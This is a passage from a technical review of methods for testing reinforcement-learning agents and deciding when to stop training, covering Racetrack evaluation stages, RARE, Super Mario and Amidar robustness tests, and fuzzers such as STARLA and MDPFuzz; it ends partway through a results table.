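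Low variance alone doesn't show that a policy is good, since a policy that crashes from every cell could have a variance near zero. The result is convincing because the average return didn't fall and results from the dead-end streets improved. When the researchers used goal probability for the scores, goal probability also rose on Maze and River, usually by more in the dead ends than elsewhere, but not on Barto-big.

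In the 2023 experiments, the reduction in variance was smaller, up to about 40%. These results are from the best of several runs instead of the average, so they are a weaker guide to what a single new run would achieve. The map average also concealed the effect of evaluation stages for agents trained on Maze with dueling DQN, a variant that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Average return over the map was roughly equal with and without evaluation stages, but return in the selected difficult regions was clearly higher with them.

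Starting in difficult places helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds there. Advantage actor-critic is a policy-gradient method in which a second network estimates how good the agent's choices are. Without evaluation stages, it drove perfectly near the goal but never found the goal from most of the map. Adding the stages enlarged the area it solved, but it still did much worse than the DQN agents. On MiniGrid, where an agent must avoid moving obstacles on a grid, both uses of the scores improved DQN. For dueling DQN, goal probability over the whole grid rose with prioritised replay but fell slightly with changed starts.

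Meerkamp's results on a small map suggest why starting more often in weak cells helps little on simple maps. With 50% noise, the best agents from ordinary training reached the goal 92.67% of the time on average, and those that started more often in weak cells reached it 92.83% of the time. Even the best possible policy, which Meerkamp calculated exactly, reaches it only 95.41% of the time. Almost every route also led through the same few cells, so changing the starts made little difference to the experience the agent replayed.

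Each agent in the comparisons had the same number of training episodes, not counting the episodes used for testing. Ten maps of Maze at 738 episodes per cell would require about 4.5 million test episodes, about 40 times the number used for training. Test episodes are much faster because the network isn't learning and many can run at once, but at Meerkamp's speeds the ten maps would still take about as long as 57,000 more training episodes. The results therefore show that the method makes better use of a given number of training episodes, but not that it beats longer ordinary training for the same computing time.

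### Regions that cannot improve

Evaluation stages as described so far need a task with many possible starting states. They also direct practice towards any cell with a low score, even if no policy could do better there. For example, a car on very slippery ground next to a wall may crash often even under the best policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called RARE, which Gros and colleagues first presented in 2024. During training, RARE saves states that seem useful for learning, either because the network's value estimates there are inconsistent or because the states are unfamiliar. It reduces the saved states to a fixed number, tests the policy from each one, and starts some later episodes from them. This requires a simulator that can restore a saved state,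 or a second policy that can drive the agent back to it.

RARE then ranks states by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the current one. The best achievable score is normally unknown, so RARE substitutes the best score that it has previously measured in nearby states:

estimated regret(s) = E_best(s) − E(s)

If the method has no earlier score for the neighbourhood, it sets E_best to 1, which gives a new area high priority. As in the earlier method, the estimates can determine either where episodes start or which experience the agent replays. An additional weight makes the agent practise more from the task's original starting states when the policy does badly from them.

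In one Racetrack task, the car could start only from two cells in a corner, far from the goal. DQN reached the goal with probability 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that returns to rarely visited states, and 0.74 for RARE. RARE also did better than the other methods on Maze and on a larger map, but about the same as most of them on River. These averages leave out agents that never learned to reach the goal, so they don't measure how often a training run fails completely.

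To test the regret estimate separately, the researchers designed a map with a narrow alley where even a perfect driver would often crash. The agent practised in the alley too much without the estimate. When the estimate was added, the agent still practised there but spent more time in places where it could improve, and its final return and goal probability were higher.

RARE's estimate of regret can fall to zero in areas where the policy could still improve. Suppose the policy scores 0.2 in an isolated area where 0.9 is possible. RARE gives the area high priority after the first test. If the score is still 0.2 at the next test, and no nearby state has done better, the estimated regret is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although the policy has learned nothing there. A rule that ended training once estimated regret was low everywhere could therefore end training too early, at a plateau, just as rules based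 on a flat reward curve can.

### A minimum score for every region

Meerkamp suggests a simple stopping criterion, which is to end training when the car reaches the goal at least 90% of the time from every position. In general, training would stop when

min E(r) ≥ f

where the minimum is over all regions and f is the required floor. Any floor above 0.25 would have rejected the 90,000-episode policy on Barto-big, despite its having the highest average return. Meerkamp didn't try the criterion, however, and instead picked the best agent by its average goal probability. The later experiments trained for a fixed number of episodes, so they don't show how well a regional floor would work in practice.

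Sampling error makes such a floor strict. Suppose a policy succeeds 92% of the time from every one of Maze's 606 cells, and the tester runs 738 episodes from each. By chance, about 15 to 20 cells would score below 90%, so the policy would almost certainly fail the test. By contrast, a cell with a true success rate of 85% would score 90% or higher less than once in 10,000 tests. The rule is therefore more likely to prolong training unnecessarily than to accept a seriously weak cell. To avoid wasted training, the tester can run another 26,492 episodes from each cell that narrowly failed. For 17 cells, that takes about as many episodes as the original map.

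A tester who wants a guarantee for the whole map needs larger samples from the start. With 95% confidence in each cell, about 30 of the 606 estimates could still be off by more than 0.05. To be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.05, the tester can divide κ by the number of cells, which raises the requirement from 738 to 2,020 episodes per cell. Each cell would then need an estimated success rate of at least 0.95 to establish that its true rate is at least 0.90.

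The floor must also be achievable. With 50% noise, even a perfect policy may score below 90% in some cells, and training would then never end if the rule required 90% everywhere. On a small map, the tester can calculate the best possible score for each cell and require the policy to come within, say, five percentage points of it. Larger tasks need a maximum number of episodes. If a region is still below the floor at that point, the tester can't tell from the result whether the region is too hard or the agent has had too little useful practice there.

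Single cells can also change quickly. Meerkamp mapped one agent every 1,000 episodes, and some cells switched between good and bad from one map to the next. When a policy passes, the tester should save that checkpoint, because the policy might fail after another 1,000 episodes of training.

### States that the map leaves out

Each cell in a Racetrack heat map stands for one state, with the car at rest. Gros and colleagues count up to 155,136 states on Maze, or 256 velocities for each of the 606 cells, although the car can't reach many of these states. A cell can therefore have a high score even if a car entering it at speed is certain to crash. Episodes from other cells test some of these moving states, but only those the policy tends to reach. The map is little help in predicting how the policy would do if deployed in a car that was already moving.

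A region can also contain very different situations. In MiniGrid, *DSMC Evaluation Stages* groups all states with the agent in the same cell into one region, regardless of which way the agent faces or where the six obstacles are. The heat maps average over these states, so a cell's score can hide a dangerous arrangement of obstacles. Testing every arrangement is impractical; a related MiniGrid task in the RARE experiments has about 30 billion states.

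The problem is harder still when positions and speeds are continuous. Scherer's 2025 bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, combined RARE with Proximal Policy Optimization and with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that also rewards varied actions. The agents were simulated robots that had to drive in a circle or reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Scherer's program sorted saved states into cells by horizontal position. In the second task, the hazards moved to new random places in every episode, so states in the same cell could require quite different actions. Scherer acknowledges that this may have kept RARE from identifying the critical states.

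RARE had mixed results. In one version of the circle task, it slightly lowered the average survival rate of a car trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, but it reduced the standard deviation across five training runs from 0.22 to 0.06. In a harder version with a simpler robot, ordinary Soft Actor-Critic survived almost every episode, and both forms of RARE did considerably worse. Scherer chose which checkpoints to test by their training reward. Because RARE's training episodes include restarts from difficult states, the checkpoint with the highest training reward may not be the best one from the normal starting position.

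One comparison in the goal task shows that the choice of score matters as much as the choice of regions. With rewards only for reaching goals, an ordinary agent survived 85% of episodes and had an average return of 1.30, while an agent trained with RARE survived 36% and had an average return of 5.58. Each goal was worth 5 points, so the ordinary agent rarely reached one, and Scherer suspects that it survived mainly by doing little. With only one training run per method, these figures are weak evidence about RARE itself. But a stopping rule that required 80% survival would have accepted the ordinary agent, even though it seldom reached a goal. Goal probability in Racetrack avoids this problem because a car that stays still never reaches the goal.

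## Super Mario Bros. and Amidar: starting trained agents in unfamiliar states

A Racetrack map has few enough cells for a tester to start the car from every one of them. A video game level has far too many states for that, so the tester has to pick a few, preferably ones where the agent is likely to go wrong. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* for agents that play Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right and can die by falling into a pit or running into an enemy. They trained the agents for twice as long as the tutorial behind their learning program suggested. They stopped after 80,000 episodes because they had seen little improvement since episode 40,000, so anyone relying on the learning curve would have considered the agents finished.

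The researchers trained three agents with different sets of moves, using double DQN, a version of DQN that uses separate networks to choose the next action and to estimate its value. The *two-move* agent could only run fast or jump to the right. The *basic* agent could also move slowly in either direction. The *complex* agent had the largest set of actions. It could also press up and down, but it couldn't run left. All three agents earned up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost a little for the time they took, and lost 25 points for dying.

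### Finding the dangerous moments in a level

The safety test begins with an ordinary search program that has no neural network:

1. Search for a solution. A depth-first search tries an action, then another from the state that follows, and so on. When Mario dies, it backs up and tries a different action. It ends when it has found a sequence of actions that completes the level, the *reference path*.
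2. Mark the *boundary states*. These are the states on the reference path to which the search had to back up because the actions it tried first led to death.
3. Replay the reference path up to a boundary state, then let the trained agent take over.
4. Run the agent for 40 steps. The test fails if Mario dies within those steps and passes otherwise. Repeat each test ten times, because chance affects the outcome.

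Formally, a state is *bad* if every policy is certain to die from there, and a boundary state is one that isn't bad but has an action that can lead to a bad state. The same action can have different outcomes in a game with chance events, so the search has to try each action several times. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries, which is 22 for an outcome with a probability of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%.

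The reference path continues from every boundary state to the end of the level, which shows that a player can survive each one. The search used only the two moves that all three agents had, so no agent lacked the necessary actions. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

The researchers built three kinds of test suite from the boundary states. The *simple* suite has one test per boundary state, which starts the agent in that state. The *interval* suite also starts the agent from each state up to m steps earlier or later on the reference path, giving 2m + 1 tests per boundary state. Both suites start the agent only on the reference path, because no agent could succeed from a state on the wrong side of the boundary.

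The *action-combination* suite starts k steps before the boundary state and plays every possible sequence of k actions, one per test, before the agent takes over. With A available actions, this makes A^k tests per boundary state, so for k = 2, two actions give four tests and six actions give 36. The researchers discard a test if its opening actions alone consistently end the episode, but some of the remaining tests may still be unfair, since this rule doesn't exclude a sequence that leaves Mario alive above a pit with no way to get out.

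### Failures at the boundary states

In the simple suite, the complex agent died in about 38% of the tests. The two-move agent died least often, in 10%. All three agents failed some tests in every suite.

The 38% figure measures how well the agent recovers once it is in trouble. The learning curve shows this only to the extent that the agent gets into the same trouble by itself. The figure isn't the chance of dying in a normal game, because the suite gives every boundary state the same weight, and an agent that plays from the beginning may get past the same pit at a different speed or with an earlier jump.

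The complex agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training. Every episode starts at the beginning of the level, so the agent practises the first few jumps in almost every episode but reaches the later ones only if it survives the earlier ones.

Testing only at the exact boundary state can miss a weakness a few steps away. At boundary states 3 and 4, the interval suite found deaths that the simple suite had missed. Ten repetitions can also miss a weakness. If the agent dies 10% of the time from some state, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving all ten attempts. In one additional experiment, the simple suite recorded a failure at a boundary state where a larger suite recorded none, even though the larger suite included the same test.

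The researchers also trained agents for 80,000 episodes on the game's second level, which has more boundary states. All the agents did considerably worse there. Even the two-move agent, again the safest, died almost every time it was started in several of these states.

### Taking over partway through an evolved run

The boundary states all lie on one path through the level. To reach a wider range of states, the researchers used fuzz testing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many varied inputs. Here the inputs are sequences of button presses, and a genetic algorithm evolves them from the reference path. In each of 50 generations, it makes 50 new sequences, mostly by inserting, removing, changing or appending short blocks of actions, and sometimes by joining the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. It scores each sequence by

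F = 2C + 1.5R⁺ + (1 − |R⁻|)

where C is the number of newly visited states, R⁺ the positive reward and R⁻ the negative reward, all rescaled to at most 1 in size. Sequences with high scores are more likely to produce offspring, and the algorithm keeps the best one from each generation for testing. The large weight on C favours sequences that reach new places, while the rewards favour ones that still make progress through the level.

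In the test, the program plays the first 20 actions of a randomly chosen evolved sequence, then hands control to the agent until the episode ends. It compares the agent's total reward with what the sequence earns if the program keeps playing it instead. The program repeats this with handovers after 40 actions, 60 actions and so on.

This comparison gives the tester evidence of how much reward is attainable, which a learning curve does not. If a fixed list of button presses earns more than the trained agent from the same state, the agent clearly has room for improvement.

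At 20,000 episodes, none of the three agents came close to the evolved runs. At 80,000, only the two-move agent earned more than those runs even when it took over early in the level. The basic agent had barely improved in the 60,000 episodes in between. The researchers suggest that this is because it can move left, and so has many more situations to learn about than an agent that can only go forward. Its reward was still well below what was possible, but continuing to train it in the same way would probably have been a waste of time.

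On the second level, longer training didn't help any of the agents, and the two-move agent did better after 40,000 episodes than after 80,000. No agent matched the evolved runs until the handover came very late in the level. Late handovers are an easier and less informative test than early ones, because the evolved sequence has already got Mario past several dangerous places and both totals include the reward from the shared opening.

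### How closely reward and safety agree

At 20,000 episodes, the basic agent had the fewest deaths in the simple suite but also the lowest reward. This can happen because a test only requires Mario to stay alive for 40 steps, and an agent that makes little progress meets fewer dangers. Scherer's simulated robot also seemed to survive mainly by doing little. At 80,000 episodes, the two-move agent had both the fewest deaths and the highest reward.

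Across all agents, test suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7. Agents that earned more reward usually died less, so ranking them by reward would order them by safety much better than guessing would. The learning curve is therefore a useful guide to safety, and when it is still rising steeply, it is reasonable to expect further training to make the agent safer too.

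A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variation in failures unexplained (0.7² = 0.49). It probably also overstates how well a learning curve can predict failures. The reward used here appears to be what the agents collected during the safety tests, where a death subtracts 25 points and ends the episode, so frequent deaths lower the reward directly. A learning curve instead shows the reward from episodes that begin at the start of the level. The correlation also pools agents with different action sets, so it doesn't show that any particular agent became safer as its reward rose.

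The complex agent may have died so often because the penalty for death was too small to make it careful. Training used a discount factor of 0.9, so the penalty for a death 20 steps ahead lowers the value of the current state by only 25 × 0.9^20, or about 3 points, although the agent also loses the rewards that would have followed. To give deaths more weight, the researchers kept the penalty at 25 but rewarded agents mainly for completing sections of the level and collecting power-ups. After 20,000 episodes, these agents were less safe than the ordinary ones in all but one comparison, possibly because they had learned less overall.

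### Amidar: states that an agent cannot have practised

Mario's boundary states can all occur in a normal game. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tested states that cannot. They divided the states of a game into three groups according to how an agent could get there:

- *On-policy* states are those the trained agent reaches with more than some small probability α when it follows its own policy from the usual start.
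- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would reach with more than that probability, but the trained agent doesn't.
- *Unreachable* states are valid states of the game that no policy reaches from the usual start with more than that probability.

An ordinary evaluation tests an agent only in on-policy states, the ones it reaches by following its own policy. In a simple grid world where the agent must move right at every step, it can never reach a corner behind its starting point, though it could still get to the goal if placed there.

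The researchers used Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments, scores points for walking each segment for the first time, and dies on touching any of five enemies. The game has no random events and always starts the same way. The researchers wrote their own version so they could change the positions of the player and enemies and the state of the board. They then trained a DQN agent with several standard improvements until its reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

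They produced off-policy states in three ways. In one, the agent took over partway through games that people had played. In another, it took over from a different trained agent. In the third, it interrupted its own game with 10 or 20 random actions. For the unreachable states, they changed one aspect of the game before it began. To find out whether an agent could learn to play under each change, they also trained a separate agent on each altered version:

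| Change before the game starts | Return of an agent trained with the change, relative to the original agent's normal return |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| One enemy moved 1–20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| Player starts in a random place away from enemies | 90% |

The 14% is odd because a game with fewer enemies should be easier, and it leaves unclear what score an agent could reach with that change. For the other four changes, the table shows that an agent of the same kind can learn to do reasonably well.

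The original agent did worst with filled-in segments and random starting places. It mostly stood still, and often died without completing a segment. A person who could play the normal game would hardly notice one filled-in segment, but in one example it cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though the level was slightly closer to completion.

The agent's value estimates did not indicate when it would score badly. In normal play, they were too high about as often as too low, and the errors were small. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high, and by the most where the agent scored worst. In the states with the worst scores, the activations of the network's last layer were also far from any it had produced in training, so the network represented these nearly normal boards as unfamiliar.

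### Does it matter if the agent never goes there?

An agent playing unmodified Amidar never starts with a segment already filled in, so handling that state badly doesn't reduce its reward. The same is arguably true of many off-policy states. If a policy reliably avoids a dangerous part of a Mario level, it may not matter that the agent would die there, and the time needed to train on that part could be better used elsewhere.

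Witty and colleagues reply that real applications have so many possible states that a deployed agent is likely to meet new ones. They add that unreachable states are useful to evaluators without access to the agent's training records, who can't tell which reachable states it has practised but can be sure that unreachable ones are new to it.

Another reply is that something other than the agent may decide where it starts. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human driver mid-journey. The car may be in a position the system would never have reached by itself, but the system still has to drive safely from there. They call a state *controllable* if it lies on some path with a high return and leaves enough time to continue, and argue that an agent that has mastered a task should cope with any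 such state.

They tested this on simulated walking robots, switching between agents much as Witty and colleagues had in Amidar. Each agent took over partway through another agent's successful run and had to continue without falling. Humanoid robots trained with Proximal Policy Optimization fell 3.9% of the time when continuing their own runs, but 81.6% of the time when taking over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. For Soft Actor-Critic, the rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Most of these falls were avoidable, since the other agents had continued successfully from the same states. Each agent had learned to balance with its upper body in one posture, and often fell while trying to shift into it from the other agent's posture. Four-legged robots, which are much harder to tip over, failed in only about 2% to 10% of handovers.

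In *Bad Habits*, Suau and colleagues (2023) describe a general cause of such failures, which they call policy confounding. A policy affects what the agent sees later, so it can create patterns that hold only while the agent follows its usual route. For instance, an agent that always reaches a certain corner just after an enemy has left could learn to turn there without checking for the enemy. This works until something delays the agent by a second, so the agent can fail even when the environment's rules haven't changed. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this problem from adapting to new rewards, observations or rules, and lists the relay experiments among several studies that report it.

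Such shortcuts can make an agent fail even when the game gets easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 17 Atari games, mostly to simplify them. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle's position. In one altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. Every type of agent scored lower on the altered games overall, although one still averaged above expert human scores. In a separate study with 128 people on 15 games, players who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better than the agents.

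These replies don't justify counting every failure in an artificial state against the agent. Some states are impossible for any policy, and a tester who includes them will overestimate the agent's faults. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) runs a second, independently trained policy from the same state and counts a failure only if the second policy succeeds. This rule is cautious because it also discards real faults that the two policies share.

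How much a failure matters depends on how often people or events will put the agent in such a state. Suppose a disturbance leaves a deployed agent in an unfamiliar but survivable state in one episode out of 200, and the agent fails there 38% of the time. That adds 0.19 percentage points to its failure rate, which is too small to notice on a learning curve but amounts to 1,900 failures in a million episodes. This would be unimportant in a video game but disastrous for a fleet of cars. Off-policy states of this kind belong in an acceptance test for any agent that may be pushed, interrupted or handed control. Unreachable states are better suited to diagnosis, because testing in them can show that a policy depends on a habit but doesn't directly measure how often it will fail in use.

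### Longer training and more varied training

Witty and colleagues saved checkpoints of the Amidar agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, before the reward levelled off. Reward in the normal game rose with training time, but the earlier checkpoints did slightly better in the altered games. The difference was too small to be a good argument for stopping early. A practitioner would have kept training because the curve was still rising, but these results suggest that the last stretch of training made the agent better only at the normal game.

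Changing how episodes began had a much larger effect. When each training episode started with 50 random actions, the agent's return nearly doubled in tests that began from the human players' positions and in all five altered games. It also did better than the original agent in every other condition. With one enemy out of place, it scored almost as well as the agent trained specifically for that change.

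Lan and colleagues achieved a similar improvement with the humanoid by starting some training episodes from states the agent had visited before. Their method picks five promising old states at random and restarts from the one with the lowest estimated value. In their experiments, unlike in Amidar, low value estimates helped identify the states where the agent would fail. With the same three million training steps as before, the failure rate of Soft Actor-Critic agents after taking over from one another fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. Picking an old state at random reduced it only to 19.7%. The return from normal starts didn't fall, so an ordinary learning curve would have shown little of this change.

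The starting states need enough variety. When the researchers started episodes from the runs of one other agent, the humanoid's failure rate rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the humanoid had adapted too closely to that agent's style. The rate fell to 13.2% when they used runs from 16 other agents.

*Explore-Go* (2024) gives a reason why practising in more reachable states could also help an agent in unreachable ones. Suppose a game's background colour happens to indicate the correct action in every state the agent usually visits. The agent may then learn to respond to the colour. If it also practises in states where the same action is right but the colour is different, it is more likely to learn to ignore colour, and so to cope with colours it has never seen. The example is constructed, but the argument fits the Amidar results.

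In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used Super Mario Bros. to compare longer training with training aimed at known weaknesses. They took double DQN agents that had trained for 15,000 episodes and trained some copies the same way for another 15,000. For the others, they collected examples of safe play near the boundary states where the agent had failed, mixed these with the agent's own experience, and retrained it in two rounds of 5,000 episodes. Producing the examples took 5,000 simulated episodes, so both groups used the same total number of episodes.

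On the third level, the additional ordinary training improved neither reward nor safety. On the fourth, where the original agent already earned a high reward, it sometimes made the agent less safe. Retraining near the failures worked better in the end, but it took two rounds. On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, so the agent was less safe overall until the second round. After that, only one test still failed, in three of the five runs. On the third level, the agent passed nearly all the tests after the first round but still earned a low reward because it kept dying at a place the tests didn't cover. The researchers had to add examples from that place before the second round.

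As this last case shows, when a test suite also guides training, the agent practises near the states in the suite, so good results there become weak evidence of how it will do in the rest of the level. A tester who wants to use boundary states to decide when to stop training should keep some of them out of the retraining and test the agent on those separately.

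## Automated fault search in agents with high reward

A simple search could find the dangerous moments in a Super Mario Bros. level because wrong moves there soon lead to death. Many other tasks can't be searched this way, so testers have looked for rare failures by searching for starting states with low reward. This works less well as the agent improves. CartPole is an extreme case. As Lin, Meng and Zheng point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), every CartPole test that the agent passes has a return of exactly 500, so the returns don't show which passes were nearly failures.

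Their CartPole agent failed 226 of 100,000 random tests, which began from a wider range of positions and speeds than usual. Even if all those failures had scored zero, its average return would have been 498.9, well above the usual threshold of 475. A sample of 100 such episodes would include no failures about 80% of the time. Random testing would need about 440 tests to find one failure. Running that many takes seconds in CartPole, but in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, Kang and colleagues completed only about 2,400 random tests in 12 hours.

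Researchers have therefore built tools designed to find failures in fewer tests, and have compared them on standard benchmark agents. Many of these tools favour tests that "cover" something new, but the definition of coverage varies widely between tools.

### STARLA: learning which episodes are likely to fail

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA. This method looks for *functional faults*, episodes that reach an unsafe state, but not *reward faults*, episodes whose return is too low. In its CartPole task, a functional fault occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, but not when the pole falls. In its version of Mountain Car, a functional fault occurs when the car crosses the left edge of the valley.

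The method works as follows:

1. Collect episodes. For CartPole, the researchers used 1,500 episodes of the trained agent from random starts and 611 episodes from its training, mostly late ones. Of these 2,111 episodes, 733 contained a fault.
2. Group similar states into *abstract states*.
3. Describe each episode by a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states occurred in it. Train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the probability of a fault from this list.
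4. Evolve new episodes with a genetic algorithm. It favours episodes with a low return, a high predicted probability of a fault, or actions that the agent only narrowly preferred to the alternatives. It makes new episodes by joining parts of two episodes that share an abstract state, or by slightly altering one state and letting the agent continue.
5. Run the resulting episodes, because a joined episode may be impossible. Keep only those that the agent can carry out and that end in a fault.
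6. Train a decision tree on faulty and normal episodes to obtain short rules that describe the faults.

The grouping in step 2 uses the agent's own value estimates. If Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects after taking action a in state s, then two states belong together when

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a

where the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 1, for example, a state with estimates of 14.2 for left and 15.7 for right belongs with one whose estimates are 14.9 and 15.1, because both pairs round up to 15 and 16.

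The failure predictor's accuracy depends heavily on d. At d = 0.005, the CartPole data contained 195,073 abstract states, and the predictor was right 63% of the time, about as often as if it had always predicted "no fault". At d = 1, there were 1,035 abstract states and the accuracy was 97%. At d = 100, there were four, and accuracy fell to 77%. Very small abstract states seldom recur from one episode to the next, while very large ones mix safe states with dangerous ones.

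The researchers compared STARLA with random testing on the same number of executed episodes. They did this once without counting the episodes used to start the search, which a tester may already have, and once with those included:

| Task and budget | Episodes | Faults, random testing | Faults, STARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, search only | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 |
| CartPole, with initial episodes | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 |
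| Mountain Car, search only | 2,948 | 390 | 466 |
| Mountain Car, with initial episodes | 4,448 | 591 | 657 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more faults than random testing, and the differences were statistically significant. But random testing already found a fault in about one CartPole episode in three. After 50,000 training steps, the CartPole agent lasted only 124 of 200 steps on average, far short of the 195 that the OpenAI Gym leaderboard required. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well STARLA works on agents that nearly always succeed. STARLA might have trouble with them, because its predictor has to learn from examples of failure, and an agent that fails 0.2% of the time would produce only about three in 1,500 episodes. Episodes from training would supply more, though from earlier versions of the policy. Other researchers have used this approach with simulated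 humanoids.

The rules from step 6 are useful even where faults are common, because they show what kinds of situation lead to faults. One CartPole rule predicts a fault if an episode includes two particular abstract states but not a third. In the first two, the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent can save the pole only by driving off the track. In the third, the cart is right of centre but still has room to recover. A developer could conclude that the agent needs more practice at correcting a drift early. On CartPole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75% and recall of 98.90%, so they raised few false alarms and missed few faults.

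Zolfagharian and colleagues conclude that reward and the probability of a functional fault "are not always related". In CartPole, for example, an episode in which the cart leaves the track at step 190 has a return of 190 and contains a fault, while an episode in which the pole falls at step 50 has a lower return and no fault. In *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) describes a car that gets more reward by ignoring a stop sign and arriving sooner. These arguments rest on individual cases rather than a measured correlation. In the Super Mario Bros. experiments, where agents lost points for dying, those with higher reward usually died less. How well reward indicates safety seems to depend largely on how heavily the task penalises the unsafe outcome.

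### MDPFuzz: looking for unfamiliar sequences of states

STARLA needs the agent's value estimates and some of its training episodes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a fuzzer that needs neither. It changes only the starting state of an episode and observes the states and rewards that follow.

MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states and picks one at random, giving preference to those where a small change in the start has a large effect on the return. It alters the chosen start slightly, runs the agent from there and records any crash. If the agent doesn't crash, the new start joins the pool under either of two conditions: its return was lower than that of the start it came from, or the episode passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states. The condition about unfamiliar sequences is the coverage guidance. MDPFuzz measures familiarity by a probability density,

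p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

where the product runs over the steps of the episode. It estimates the densities p with Gaussian mixture models, which describe past states as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A low result means that earlier tests produced few similar sequences.

In 12-hour searches, Pang and colleagues found more than 80 crashes in each of five systems, three of them trained by reinforcement learning. They reported that the fuzzer found far fewer crashes without coverage guidance. In tests of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the unguided version almost stopped finding new crashes after four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight.

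They also used the crashes to retrain the ACAS Xu networks, which had learned from labelled examples rather than rewards. Another 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average return over 3,000 ordinary starting states only went from 30.73 to 30.74, so someone looking at that measure alone would have seen neither a reason for the extra training nor a benefit from it.

### The replication without coverage guidance

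*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports problems in the original code that greatly weaken the evidence for coverage guidance. In a task where several agents had to reach landmarks without colliding, a bug replaced the starting positions in the pool with final ones. As a result, many tests began when the episode was nearly over. The code included a version without coverage guidance for only one task, a two-legged walker, and that version still calculated coverage without using it, which slowed it down.

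Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bug in the code and repeated the comparison on four tasks. The version without coverage guidance found more faults on three of them, and the guided version found more only in CARLA. With the bug still present, guidance also appeared to help in the landmark task, which suggests that the bug had affected the original results.

Speed explained part of the difference. Except in CARLA, the version without guidance ran the same number of tests in less than half the time. To remove the effect of speed, the researchers reimplemented both versions and gave each 5,000 tests, however long they took. They used the four original tasks and added CartPole, Lunar Lander and a taxi task. Removing coverage guidance increased the number of faults found by 175% for ACAS Xu and by 33% in CARLA, and made no significant difference on the other five tasks. The ACAS Xu figure is uncertain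 because results varied widely over the five runs. The researchers also tried three thresholds for familiarity and 20 combinations of the other settings, and found none that justified the guidance.

The formula for familiarity may be part of the problem. It multiplies one ratio per step, so small differences compound. Over 100 steps, ratios of 0.9 give a product of about 0.00003, and ratios of 1.1 give about 14,000. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, which makes them a poor way to rank sequences. Even an accurate measure of novelty would be limited, since an unfamiliar sequence of states can be safe.

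With or without coverage guidance, the fuzzer found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks, so the rest of the fuzzer did help. The exception was Lunar Lander, where the agent failed only about 0.5% of the time and all three methods did equally well, even though the failures were clustered, which should have given a good search an advantage.

### Hard tests first, then evenly spaced ones

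For agents like this one, Lin and colleagues propose ignoring reward and using what people already know about the task. Their method, Priority Random Testing, first tests the starting conditions that a person would expect to be hardest, then spreads tests evenly over the rest.

It does both by placing each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones. Suppose a starting condition ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that goes at 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest. For a task with several starting conditions, the method sets them one at a time, beginning with the one that has the largest gap. At each stage it considers only earlier tests close to the values already chosen for the new test.

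This rule tries extreme values early. In CartPole, these are the hardest starts, with the cart far from the centre and moving fast, and the pole tilted. In Mountain Car, the researchers expected the hardest start to be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, so they added a step that swaps extreme values with middle ones.

They tested four agents that failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests, and counted how many tests each method needed to find the first failure. One of the rival methods was CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. CureFuzz trains a small network to imitate the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. Where the imitation is poor, the fuzzer has seen few similar states, so it treats the test as novel. Another rival, quality-diversity search, looks for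 failures while trying to produce many different kinds of behaviour. A third uses a generative model to propose tests. The table gives averages over 20 searches:

| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
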